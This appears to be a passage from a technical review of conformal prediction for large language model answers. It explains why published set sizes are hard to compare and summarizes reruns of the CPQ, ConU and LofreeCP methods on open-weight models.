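| Selective answering with Clopper–Pearson | Depends on the score | None | High-probability; at most a share α of answers wrong | Depends on the score | Declined |

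"None" in the third column means that the method accounts for failed sampling or returns only one answer, not that failures have no downside.

Noorani and colleagues point out that CPQ can use LofreeCP's score. That score would then rank the sampled answers, and the "everything else" label would replace the infinite threshold.

### Why published set sizes can't be ranked

Average set sizes are hard to compare across papers because papers measure them differently. One difference is the rule for counting an answer as correct. Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from LLaMA-3.1-8B and varied how similar an answer had to be to the reference to count as correct. Sampling failed on 0.7% of questions at a similarity threshold of 0.5 and on 10.1% at 0.7. In a calibration set of 99, that is about one failure or about ten. For the same model and answers, LofreeCP's threshold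 at α = 0.10 would be finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

The other differences arise after scoring. Suppose ConU's sets for the 84 successful questions in the example hold 588 samples with 105 distinct meanings, and four of these sets are empty. For the 15 failed questions, six sets are empty and the other nine hold 12 distinct meanings in total. The same run can then produce any of these results:

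| Questions counted | Unit of size | Coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 with a correct sample | Every sample | 91.7% | 7.00 |
| 84 with a correct sample | Distinct meanings | 91.7% | 1.25 |
| The 80 of these with a non-empty set | Distinct meanings | 96.3% | 1.31 |
| All 99 | Distinct meanings | 77.8% | 1.18 |

The last row has the smallest average set size but also the lowest coverage, so comparing rows by size alone would make it look best. Including the failed questions lowers the average because many of their sets are empty.

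Published papers differ in all of these ways. For example, Wang and colleagues exclude failed questions from ConU's calibration set, while Su and colleagues keep them in LofreeCP's and count empty sets in their averages. Noorani and colleagues leave the "everything else" label out of the set size and report its frequency separately. In a small test with Qwen3.5-35B, *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* reports an average set size of 2.66 without a similar label and 3.48 with it.

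A familiar name in a results table may also refer to a different method. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline adapted from TRON for multiple-choice questions. It scores each option by the negative logarithm of its probability, whereas TRON counts sampled answers. The matchability paper has a baseline inspired by ConU that uses only the share of the largest group, even during calibration, without checking which group is correct. The paper's author says this baseline doesn't reproduce ConU. Results for these baselines are therefore weak evidence about the original methods.

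Xin and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also enlarge the set. Their method averages scores over several rewordings, and its sets were up to two to four times smaller than those of baselines that use raw probabilities. But most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

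According to the matchability paper, a comparison with ConU requires the same generated answers, correctness rule, test questions and unit of set size. The methods should also reach the same coverage over all questions and offer the same kind of guarantee. Otherwise, a method may have smaller sets only because its coverage is lower or its guarantee is weaker.

### Independent comparisons

The LofreeCP, TRON and SConU papers all compare token probabilities with text-only scores, but they come from the developers of text-only or mixed methods and use models from 2023 and 2024.

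A literature search in early December 2026 found no independent comparison of the two approaches on free-text questions. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) describes one score of each kind: the negative log-likelihood of an answer and a text-only score based on LofreeCP. An independent test could apply both scores to the same sampled answers, but it would need an open-weight model, because *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes all current state-of-the-art models as black-box.

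The matchability paper reruns CPQ's calibration step. This is the closest thing to an outside test of a text-only method, although the paper proposes a rival method. The rerun covers 29 combinations of model and dataset, using Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. It samples 50 answers per question and targets 90% coverage, counting the "everything else" label as a success.

CPQ's calibration step put the label on every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. On average, 85% of sets had the label and coverage was 98.7%, far above the target. Sampling had failed on roughly a third of questions, so even a perfect detector of failures would have had to put the label on about a quarter of sets to reach the target. The rival method's detector put it on 46% of sets, and coverage was 92.4%.

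The likely cause is repeated mistakes, which push CPQ's threshold up to 2. The share of answers that appeared only once barely distinguished failed questions from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.55. The sampling may have made this worse. The answers came from five rewordings of each question at a temperature of 0.5, which encourages repetition, and the Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from one distribution.

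The rerun is still not a full test of CPQ, because it used a fixed number of samples instead of CPQ's adaptive sampling. The rival detector was also trained on the other combinations, which could include the same questions answered by different models. It may therefore have learned which questions are hard, an advantage it would not have on new questions. Even so, the rerun is a reason to doubt that the low label rates in CPQ's original experiments carry over to harder factual questions.

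### Do newer models remove the problem?

The same paper compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on 2,104 questions from six datasets, with 50 samples per question. The share of questions with at least one accepted answer was 61.1% for the 8B model and 66.0% for the 32B model. The share rose from 64.0% to 77.5% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, but only from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA. Even the larger model produced no accepted answer to most SimpleQA questions, so it could not come close to 90% coverage there without a label or refusals.

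Asking a second model helps somewhat. In another experiment, sets from the first model covered 62.3% of questions on average, and sets from Phi-4 covered 70.6%. At least one of the two models had sampled a correct answer for 76.6% of questions. But the system needed a rule for when to switch, and switching sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The best practical rule that passed half the questions to Phi-4 covered 67.4%, less than using Phi-4 for every question.

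The test with Qwen3.5-35B used only 30 test questions from each of three factual datasets. Coverage was 97.8% when the label counted as a success and 68.9% when it did not. The label appeared in 82% of sets, but sampling had failed in only about a third of those cases.

All of these models are open-weight. The December search found no results for any set-building method on the leading proprietary models of late 2026. Those models probably fail less often on trivia, but they may repeat their remaining mistakes more consistently. Users can measure the failure rate on their own questions fairly cheaply. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, ten short answers to each of 99 questions cost about $13, although someone still has to check which are correct.
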